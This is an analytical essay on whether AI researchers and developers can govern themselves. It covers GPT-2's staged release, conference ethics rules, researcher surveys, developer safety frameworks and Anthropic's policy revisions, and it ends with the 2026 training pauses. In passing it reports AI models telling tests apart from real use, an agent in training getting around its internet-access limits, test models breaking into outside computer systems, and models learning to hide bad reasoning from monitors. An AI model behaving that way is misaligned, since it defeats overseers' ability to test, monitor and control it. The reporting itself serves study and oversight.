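Persuasion failed or never took place in the more important cases. The Brown students emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice, got no reply, and published their model without consulting OpenAI's policy staff. Salesforce's researchers discussed the ethics of release at length and consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, but they did not contact OpenAI's policy team either. One of their arguments for releasing the model was that self-regulation by scientists could not adequately control misuse, and their own release helped to make self-regulation fail.

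Companies that sold computing also had a reason to help people copy GPT-2. Google gave Leahy free computing that he valued at about $43,000, and gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth. One of the students told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that showed off its chips, and that its staff had asked the students to release their model quietly. He thought a patient person could have trained such a model for under $10,000.

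Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. An OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release the original. OpenAI also reported that the machine-written disinformation it feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. There may therefore have been little harm to prevent, which makes the episode poor evidence about whether withholding a model prevents harm. It is still good evidence about whether researchers can coordinate.

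### Why the field was an insecure footing

Shevlane attributes the difficulty mainly to how AI research works and only partly to researchers' views. Progress comes in small steps spread over many papers, so it is hard to say which step makes a model dangerous. One researcher mocked OpenAI by tweeting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 and was "dangerous now". Calling a model dangerous also implies a breakthrough, and university researchers already thought companies took too much credit, so many of them heard OpenAI's warning as a boast.

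Nobody could direct the whole field. In 2020 one leading conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Authors based solely at universities wrote 54% of them, and universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Researchers' careers depend on papers, so even a warning about a model becomes a topic for another paper. Shevlane concludes that any new rule has "a very insecure footing" in a research system that develops and shares stronger abilities paper by paper.

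The mutual adjustment that Polanyi admired depends on publication, so it cannot easily produce an agreement not to publish, even among unselfish researchers.

### Controlled access to GPT-3

OpenAI needed its colleagues' agreement far less for GPT-3, which it described in a paper in May 2020. By then it had become a profit-making company, and GPT-3 was its first product. Users sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's response, without holding a copy of the model. The company could therefore set conditions, such as a ban on targeted political messaging, and watch for breaches. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Shevlane infers that OpenAI could monitor so much text only with the help of other AI systems.

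The high cost of training large models protected this arrangement. Training GPT-3 took about $5 million of computing by one estimate, so an undergraduate with a free account could not reproduce it. One interviewee told Shevlane, "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer." When Shevlane wrote, he knew of no comparable model that anyone could download. A few companies offered similar access to their own models, though he thought they probably put less effort into monitoring.

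OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 shows that a developer can restrict the use of its own model without a law. It is weaker evidence that a community can sustain a norm, because OpenAI had control only by owning a model that few others could build. OpenAI's motive is also unclear, since keeping the model on its own servers allowed it both to prevent misuse and to charge for access. Caution therefore required less sacrifice from OpenAI than it would have from a laboratory that depended on publishing.

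### Ethics requirements at AI conferences

Conferences have some authority over the field because researchers need their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, the most prestigious conference on deep learning, began reviewing papers on ethical grounds and requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact on society. It accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year. It sent thirteen papers to ethical review and rejected four of them on ethical grounds.

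Sundaram cited the requirement as a sign that AI researchers were beginning to govern themselves, but its results were less encouraging. Researchers protested, especially about the statements. Many argued that the vast majority of papers had no social consequences, or the same ones as other papers. Shevlane found the statements generally poor, and the organisers of the 2021 conference weakened the requirement.

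The poor statements count against the claim that builders know most about hazards. Authors who had always left others to think about how their work would be used had to predict its uses, and they generally did it badly. Their complaint had some merit, because a small improvement to a training method may contribute to thousands of products, and its inventor has no special insight into any of them. Requiring statements only for work that could plausibly lead to serious harm might have produced better ones, but somebody would have had to decide which papers qualified.

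Rejection is also a limited sanction. AI researchers often post their papers online when they submit them to a conference, and conferences generally tolerate this. Rejecting a paper can deny its authors prestige, but anyone who wants to misuse the method can still read about it.

### What researchers said they wanted

A survey from the same period suggests that most researchers had some sympathy for these experiments. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the largest GPT-2, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

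Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that AI safety should have more priority than it does now. The questionnaire defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The figure was 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but that survey defined safety more narrowly, so part of the rise may come from the wording.

The survey also asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted it prioritised more. Most respondents (84%) thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.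 On average, respondents still wanted to encourage sharing the model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and company researchers in their views on sharing.

OpenAI's staged release failed even though most of the field was apparently willing to discuss harm before publishing, and few people thought that researchers must always release a model. But the survey measured what researchers favoured, not what they expected of one another, and on Bicchieri's account a norm requires both. About two in five respondents did not endorse pre-publication review, and only a handful of people had to release a model to defeat OpenAI's plan.

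Military work provides the best evidence that AI researchers can enforce a norm among themselves. In a survey of AI researchers, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on them. Few of them may ever face that choice, but Google employees had already acted on similar views. In 2018 over 3,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. However, the employees were objecting to a clear-cut decision by a single employer that needed their labour, and nobody had similar leverage over the scattered groups copying GPT-2.

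Researchers were open to outside involvement. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whom they would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest, they rated scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations highest, both above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The European Union scored 1.98. Respondents gave most Western technology companies only moderate ratings.

Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers who build products, whose norms matter most now that companies make nearly all notable models. The answers are also seven years old.

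### Release practice in 2026

In 2020 an OpenAI employee predicted to Shevlane that within two years it would seem odd that researchers had ever released everything. By 2025, Stanford HAI found, developers were releasing most notable models without their training code. That figure doesn't measure how many models people can download, since a developer may publish a model but withhold the code. But scientists have also moved towards models they cannot download. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite a study finding that scientists' use of closed models was growing by 336% a year, compared with 20% for models with published weights. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that the most capable systems are now behind "confidentiality walls".

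Withholding a strong model broke with custom in 2019 but no longer does. This change shouldn't be credited to OpenAI's experiment, because companies now also withhold models to protect products they sell. A company that withholds a model because it could be dangerous will explain the danger and let others check its tests, but one that is protecting a product has reason to keep its tests private too. Secrecy can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability while making it harder to establish whether the ability is dangerous.

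### A proposed code for alignment research

In a July 2026 paper, Navaie tries to make safety part of what researchers mean by good work. The paper concerns alignment, the problem of ensuring that highly capable systems have objectives acceptable to people. AI researchers ordinarily judge a model by its average performance, so a 99.9% success rate may look excellent. Navaie argues that alignment researchers have to care about the remaining 0.1%, because a single failure could be catastrophic. They must also allow for a model that behaves well only while being tested.

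The proposed code has eight principles. Among other things, researchers should register their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, and keep a list of what they do not know. Anyone who makes a major safety claim should commission at least one independent team to try to refute it. The requirements are stricter when more is at stake. An early speculation needs little more than a clear label, while a claim that a developer uses to justify releasing a model must normally meet all eight principles.

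The code allows researchers to depart from Merton's norm of openness when their results are dangerous. They may publish with redactions, share material only with vetted checkers, or delay release. A committee that includes someone independent of the study must approve the restriction, and its members must sign a public log giving the basic reason for the restriction and a date for reconsidering it. OpenAI had no comparable procedure for GPT-2, and Leahy was free to attribute its silence to greed.

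In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and only one person did the coding. An additional audit of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. Its text puts independent verification near zero in every group of papers, but its table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. The scoring rules award one point for strong checks by the original team, which may explain the discrepancy. Both audits suggest that AI safety research has yet to adopt a check that Merton considered basic to science.

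Navaie hopes that the code will begin a more "self-regulating phase" in AI safety research, but does not expect laboratories to adopt it one by one, because each would pay for extra checks while its competitors saved the money. Navaie therefore proposes that conferences require the evidence for acceptance, and suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Regulators would write similar requirements into codes of practice and purchasing rules. Because it relies on regulators as well as the research community's own conferences, the proposal ends up close to moderate externalism, although it begins as a professional code. No conference or laboratory has yet tested it in practice.

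### Publishers' rules on disclosing the use of AI

Academic publishing offers a recent test of the claim that practice can outpace law. Within months of ChatGPT's release, the major publishers began requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. Castellacci and colleagues, also writing in July 2026, say that academic publishing had never adapted its rules so fast. Yet three years later, only 1–2% of papers in the fields measured disclosed any use. Estimates of hidden use vary widely, but use is common enough that most authors who use AI must not be disclosing it.

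Authors have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI, because readers who learn that AI helped with a manuscript rate its quality 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. Only authors who disclose receive the lower ratings, while everyone benefits from knowing how research is produced. On this account, voluntary norms work best when breaches are visible and compliance quickly benefits those who comply, and disclosure meets neither condition. Many authors could sincerely approve of the rule and still break it, so the episode also weakens the claim that people follow rules they accept even when nobody is looking.

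The case is only an analogy for AI safety, since it concerns honesty among authors and not dangerous models. Castellacci and colleagues point out that researchers first resisted registering clinical trials in advance because doing so seemed like an admission that they were untrustworthy. Over roughly a decade, registration became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it. Researchers can evidently come to accept a norm after it is enforced as well as before.

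The paper by Castellacci and colleagues grew out of a debate in April 2026 among researchers, mostly economists and innovation scholars. The motion was that the benefits of generative AI in science outweigh the risks and that academic self-regulation is enough to manage them. Participants supported it by ten votes to six before the debate and by nine to eight afterwards. Those who changed their minds still accepted the benefits but no longer thought self-regulation was enough. The vote was too small to prove much, but in a survey of 6,215 researchers that the paper cites, 85% wanted regulatory guidance. Castellacci and colleagues want institutions to add to self-regulation without replacing it, because professional norms adapt to different fields more easily than central rules do.

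### Which premises survive

A weaker version of the claim about knowledge holds. OpenAI could study what GPT-2 did before outsiders could, and any sensible rule for such models must draw on that information. But its staff were unsure how much harm would result, and the conference statements suggest that most researchers are in a worse position to judge.

People sometimes follow a norm out of conviction even though nobody can enforce it, as Leahy did. Conviction can sustain a norm when each person's compliance does some good by itself, as with reporting odd test results. It is much less useful for withholding a model that several groups can afford to build, and even sincere believers may stop being honest when honesty would hurt them personally.

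Research communities write rules faster than legislatures do, but they don't reliably change behavior any faster, and NeurIPS weakened its requirement after one year. This supports using research practice to try out rules, provided that someone later keeps the ones that work in place.

The claim that safety is part of good work is better read as an aim for AI research than as a description of it. The bridge builders in Russell's comparison joined a profession that already held this standard. To establish it in their own field, AI researchers would have to change what earns publication, funding and promotion, which is why Navaie turns to the bodies that control those rewards.

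The remaining argument fits a company better than a scientific field. A company can tell its staff what to publish, and it may own a model that few others can afford to copy. Shevlane also saw possible strengths in focusing AI governance on corporations, while granting that many people have healthy doubts about this. None of this shows that a company will keep to a costly rule of its own. The safety frameworks that developers later wrote for themselves are a more direct test of that.

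## The safety frameworks that developers wrote for themselves

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the steps it promises to take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, when no law required it, so frameworks are the clearest case of a safety norm that began inside the industry. They are also a harder test of developers than the release experiments of 2019, because OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell when it withheld GPT-2, whereas a company that follows a framework may have to hold back a product it has already paid to train.

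### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the basic idea as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the company must have certain protections in place.

The developer first writes down a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's first policy described a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it (Anthropic, 2023).

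Next the developer tests for the ability, and it has to repeat the tests as it improves the model because the model could otherwise pass the threshold unnoticed. From October 2024, Anthropic's rule was to reassess a model once its effective compute (the computing used to train it, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of later improvements. Testers also have to work at drawing out the ability, because a model that fails a badly posed test may still have it.

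If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply safeguards that match the danger. Anthropic sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* placed the company's models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for systems that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act on their own to a limited extent. The level 3 safeguards include classifiers, which are AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's replies for dangerous content. They also include security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

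Finally, the developer decides whether to continue training the model or to release it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision and report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Anthropic went through all these steps in May 2025, when it activated its level 3 safeguards. It says it built better classifiers than it would have without its policy. Other developers also acted on their tests that year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This is good evidence that developers will accept some burden for safety without an order from outside, although all of these companies still released their models.

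The tests are the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either, since knowing biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the results arrive. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability from the testers.

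Whoever interprets an ambiguous test has a lot of discretion. Under a developer's own safety framework, that person works for the company that wrote the threshold and wants to sell the model.

### From one policy to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, before Anthropic's first policy that September. If so, the frameworks were not entirely an industry invention, because the idea came from people outside the companies, though they belonged to the same research community.

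OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul, agreeing to test their models for severe risks and to take any precautions the results showed were necessary. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit.

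By March 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Its December 2025 list also has twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Anthropic wanted its policy to start a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to have better safeguards, and it counts the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks as early successes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Imitation therefore explains much of what the frameworks contain.

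It is less clear that imitation explains why so many companies wrote a framework, because governments were asking for safety promises from the start. The White House obtained its first set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. The British government then asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and *Responsible Capability Scaling* was Anthropic's reply. Anthropic may not have written its policy to please officials, but these requests mean that nobody has seen frameworks arise in an industry that governments were ignoring.

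The later dates suggest more strongly that governments prompted the frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, and all twelve were signatories. The number then stayed at twelve from March to December 2025, though a norm that spreads by example should have kept spreading. The overlap partly reflects selection, because the governments had invited the leading developers to sign. Even so, the most natural reading is that three companies began the practice themselves and most of the others wrote a framework after promising governments that they would, borrowing the structure from the first three.

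Chinese developers have made similar commitments, with more state involvement. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models for safety before releasing them. An updated version in July 2025 had five more signatories and also covered the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

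That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, also published a model framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

Bengio and colleagues observe that most of these measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to require the practice by law.

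### Adopting a framework and obeying it

A developer adopts a framework by publishing it, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the developer follows it. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which reviewed its own conduct after the first year and published a list of lapses that is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the tests named in its policy without updating the policy. Some testers left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests did not establish the safety margin the policy called for, which was meant to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. The company concluded that none of this had made its models appreciably more dangerous.

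The lapses do look minor, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic reported them. An internalist can fairly say that the company treated its rules as real rules, since it met Hart's test for accepting a norm by checking itself against them and admitting where it had fallen short.

Anthropic's next changes are harder to interpret. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and noted in the new policy that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed what they had to protect against. The security standard had previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders.

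Each change may have been sensible. A first attempt at a rule usually contains mistakes, and a rule that forces people to test badly is worth changing. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company amended a rule because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient. Externalists see a risk of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of breaches that have not yet led to disaster.

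*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a definition of accountability with three conditions. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to demand reasons, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A published framework partly meets the first condition, but it does not help to meet the third unless customers, staff or investors care enough to punish a breach. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and judges developers' voluntary commitments to be the weakest in design. The ratings are his alone, and he says that other analysts might reasonably disagree on borderline cases.

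### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have tried to measure compliance by comparing companies' promises with what they have made public. The 2023 White House commitments suit this because sixteen companies eventually signed them and they cover distinct subjects. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives these average scores for sixteen companies, where 100% would mean full compliance.

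| Area | Average score | Companies scoring zero | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 | 100%, several companies |
| Attacking one's own models to find flaws ("red teaming") | 62% | 3 | 100%, OpenAI |
| Marking AI-made content | 48% | 6 | 85%, Google |
| Letting outsiders report flaws | 34.4% | 8 | 100%, OpenAI |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 11 | 75%, Anthropic |

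Companies did best at sharing research, which brings them prestige and which many would have done anyway. They did worst at protecting their model weights from thieves, which is expensive and earns little praise. Compliance seems to fall as its private benefit falls, which is roughly what an externalist would predict.

But the pattern also has a more innocent explanation. A company scored on public evidence can earn points only for what it discloses, and a sensible security team discloses very little. A company that scored zero for securing model weights may therefore have no protection, or good protection that it keeps private. Scores can also be too high, since a company can publish an impressive policy and ignore it. The averages are weak evidence of how the leading developers behave, because they include businesses such as Adobe and Palantir, which do not train frontier models. It is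 also unclear how much the pledge changed, because nobody knows what the companies would have done had they not signed it.

The Seoul commitments are simpler to check, because the signatories said they would publish frameworks. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published none. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework about AI that runs on its devices. So two in five signatories had not delivered the promised framework, although publishing it is the easiest part of the promise to keep and to check.

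### Restraint over a model's written reasoning

Another norm, which came out of technical practice, is that developers should not penalise a model during training for reasoning that looks bad. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, often with the help of a second model, and sometimes catch a plan to cheat or deceive. Researchers at OpenAI and other frontier developers, along with colleagues outside the industry, have advised against such penalties. They fear that the model would learn to write innocent reasoning while behaving as badly as before, and the developer would lose a warning sign without making the model safer. Developers mostly have to take one another's word that they follow this norm.

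This norm is one of the best examples for the internalist. The people who train these models were well placed to discover the problem, and no legislature would have thought of it. A developer that breaks the norm also makes it harder for itself to see what its model is doing, so it has a selfish reason to comply, which it does not have for a pause in development.

Developers still have reasons to break the norm. Customers may see the reasoning, so a company may want it to be short and presentable. Training a model on its final answers can also change how it reasons, even if nobody intends this. Outsiders cannot see what a developer rewarded in training, so developers' own statements are the main evidence of whether they have followed the norm. It is probably safest to treat the norm as one that leading researchers sincerely endorse but that nobody has independently shown developers to follow.

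### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause training was the most demanding in any framework. When it announced its first policy, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

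The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The 2024 exception was much broader. Anthropic might lower its protections if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then also press the American government to regulate. Both exceptions were easy to miss, and the second was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

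Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic now divides its precautions into those it will take whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone. In the first group, it promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as level 3. It also promises to report on the abilities of models that could sabotage the company's own work and on how it monitors them.

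The recommendations are much stricter. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create a new kind of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer would probably need security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. In its older policy, Anthropic presented some of these measures as its own obligations.

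Anthropic will still delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it has done at least as well. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a model.

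These commitments resemble the conditional preferences in Bicchieri's account of norms, since Anthropic will follow the stricter rule if it believes that others do. That belief is hard to form because developers keep much of their safety work private, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Such commitments may therefore rarely take effect, even if every developer would be glad to keep them.

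Anthropic offers more information in place of the pledge. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it decided to go ahead. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it calls "not hard commitments". It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets those conditions, although many of its employees see the full text and could object.

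### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected a crossed threshold to be a clear event that would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were too ambiguous. It had also expected governments to take safety more seriously as AI improved, but American politics moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also says that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research organisation, has described the highest level on its security scale for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited increased competition and the lack of effective regulation.

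Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A strict rule could therefore have made the company's account of its own models less honest.

Anthropic's main argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem, because the danger depends on every developer. If the careful developers pause while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their influence and their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concludes that pausing alone could leave the world less safe than continuing.

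It is hard to deny that the total danger depends on what everyone does. But Anthropic's conclusion also depends on what would happen after a pause, and here its argument is less convincing. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to solve the collective problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while announcing a release would not have the same effect. Anthropic's argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. This may be true, but every developer can say the same about itself, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

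Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI laboratories as worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. He grants that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

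Karnofsky's answer is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith. In giving it, he also concedes most of the externalist's case, because a promise that developers can revise at will restrains them only as long as they want it to.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They point out that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. But Anthropic led other developers to adopt frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use the change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

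Anthropic's rewrite is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the two camps' predictions. Moderate externalists expect developers to abandon a norm once it puts them at a disadvantage, but to leave its wording in place. Anthropic abandoned its pledge before that point. It says that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless competitors pressed on, had "not yet arisen". It also changed the wording openly and explained why. It kept the level 3 safeguards, which it could provide alone at what it calls a reasonable cost. The evidence from this company therefore suggests that a developer will keep a self-written rule that it can follow at a reasonable cost, but that its own conviction is not enough to sustain a rule that might make it lose its place at the frontier.

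Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson. It says in its new policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were good enough.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, although the Trust is still part of Anthropic's own structure. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the company said the revised threshold would track the danger better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy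 Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July, the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists changes to the threshold for automating AI research.

The company has also begun to report progress on its goals. One goal was to develop an in-house method of getting past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that would find at least as many weaknesses as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This looks like real progress on a hard problem, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself, which is why Williams and Freund say the company is "grading its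 own homework".

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

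## Restraint by developers in 2026 and their calls for law

Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly stopped work on their most capable models over four months, ending with Anthropic's pause in November, although no law required them to. These pauses are a harder test of developers than the safety frameworks were, because a company gives up little by writing a framework but loses time to its rivals when it stops training. On 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses while asking for stricter rules, as Grande (2026) reported for Law360.

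### What the companies stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and Meta and Google reported similar cases over the next two months, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a first pause, a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it decided to go ahead. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated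 settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was wider. By 25 September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, refer to the pause in the past tense in their 30 November memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, but don't say when it ended or which safeguards satisfied the company.

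On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so the halt may have delayed the company by only a month or two.

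Anthropic's steps in November covered both training and release. It moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic is using the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

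Anthropic's pause on general releases has no published end date. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly scornful of Amodei, reports that the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic now also waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on research for future models, except for safety research.

### What the restraint cost

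OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei makes a similar claim about a six-week delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither OpenAI nor Amodei gives a figure, but METR's findings make Amodei's claim plausible. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025.

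UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the delay, which Amodei expects to make up some, but nowhere near all, of the lost time. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so its pause on releases began just after new models had come out.

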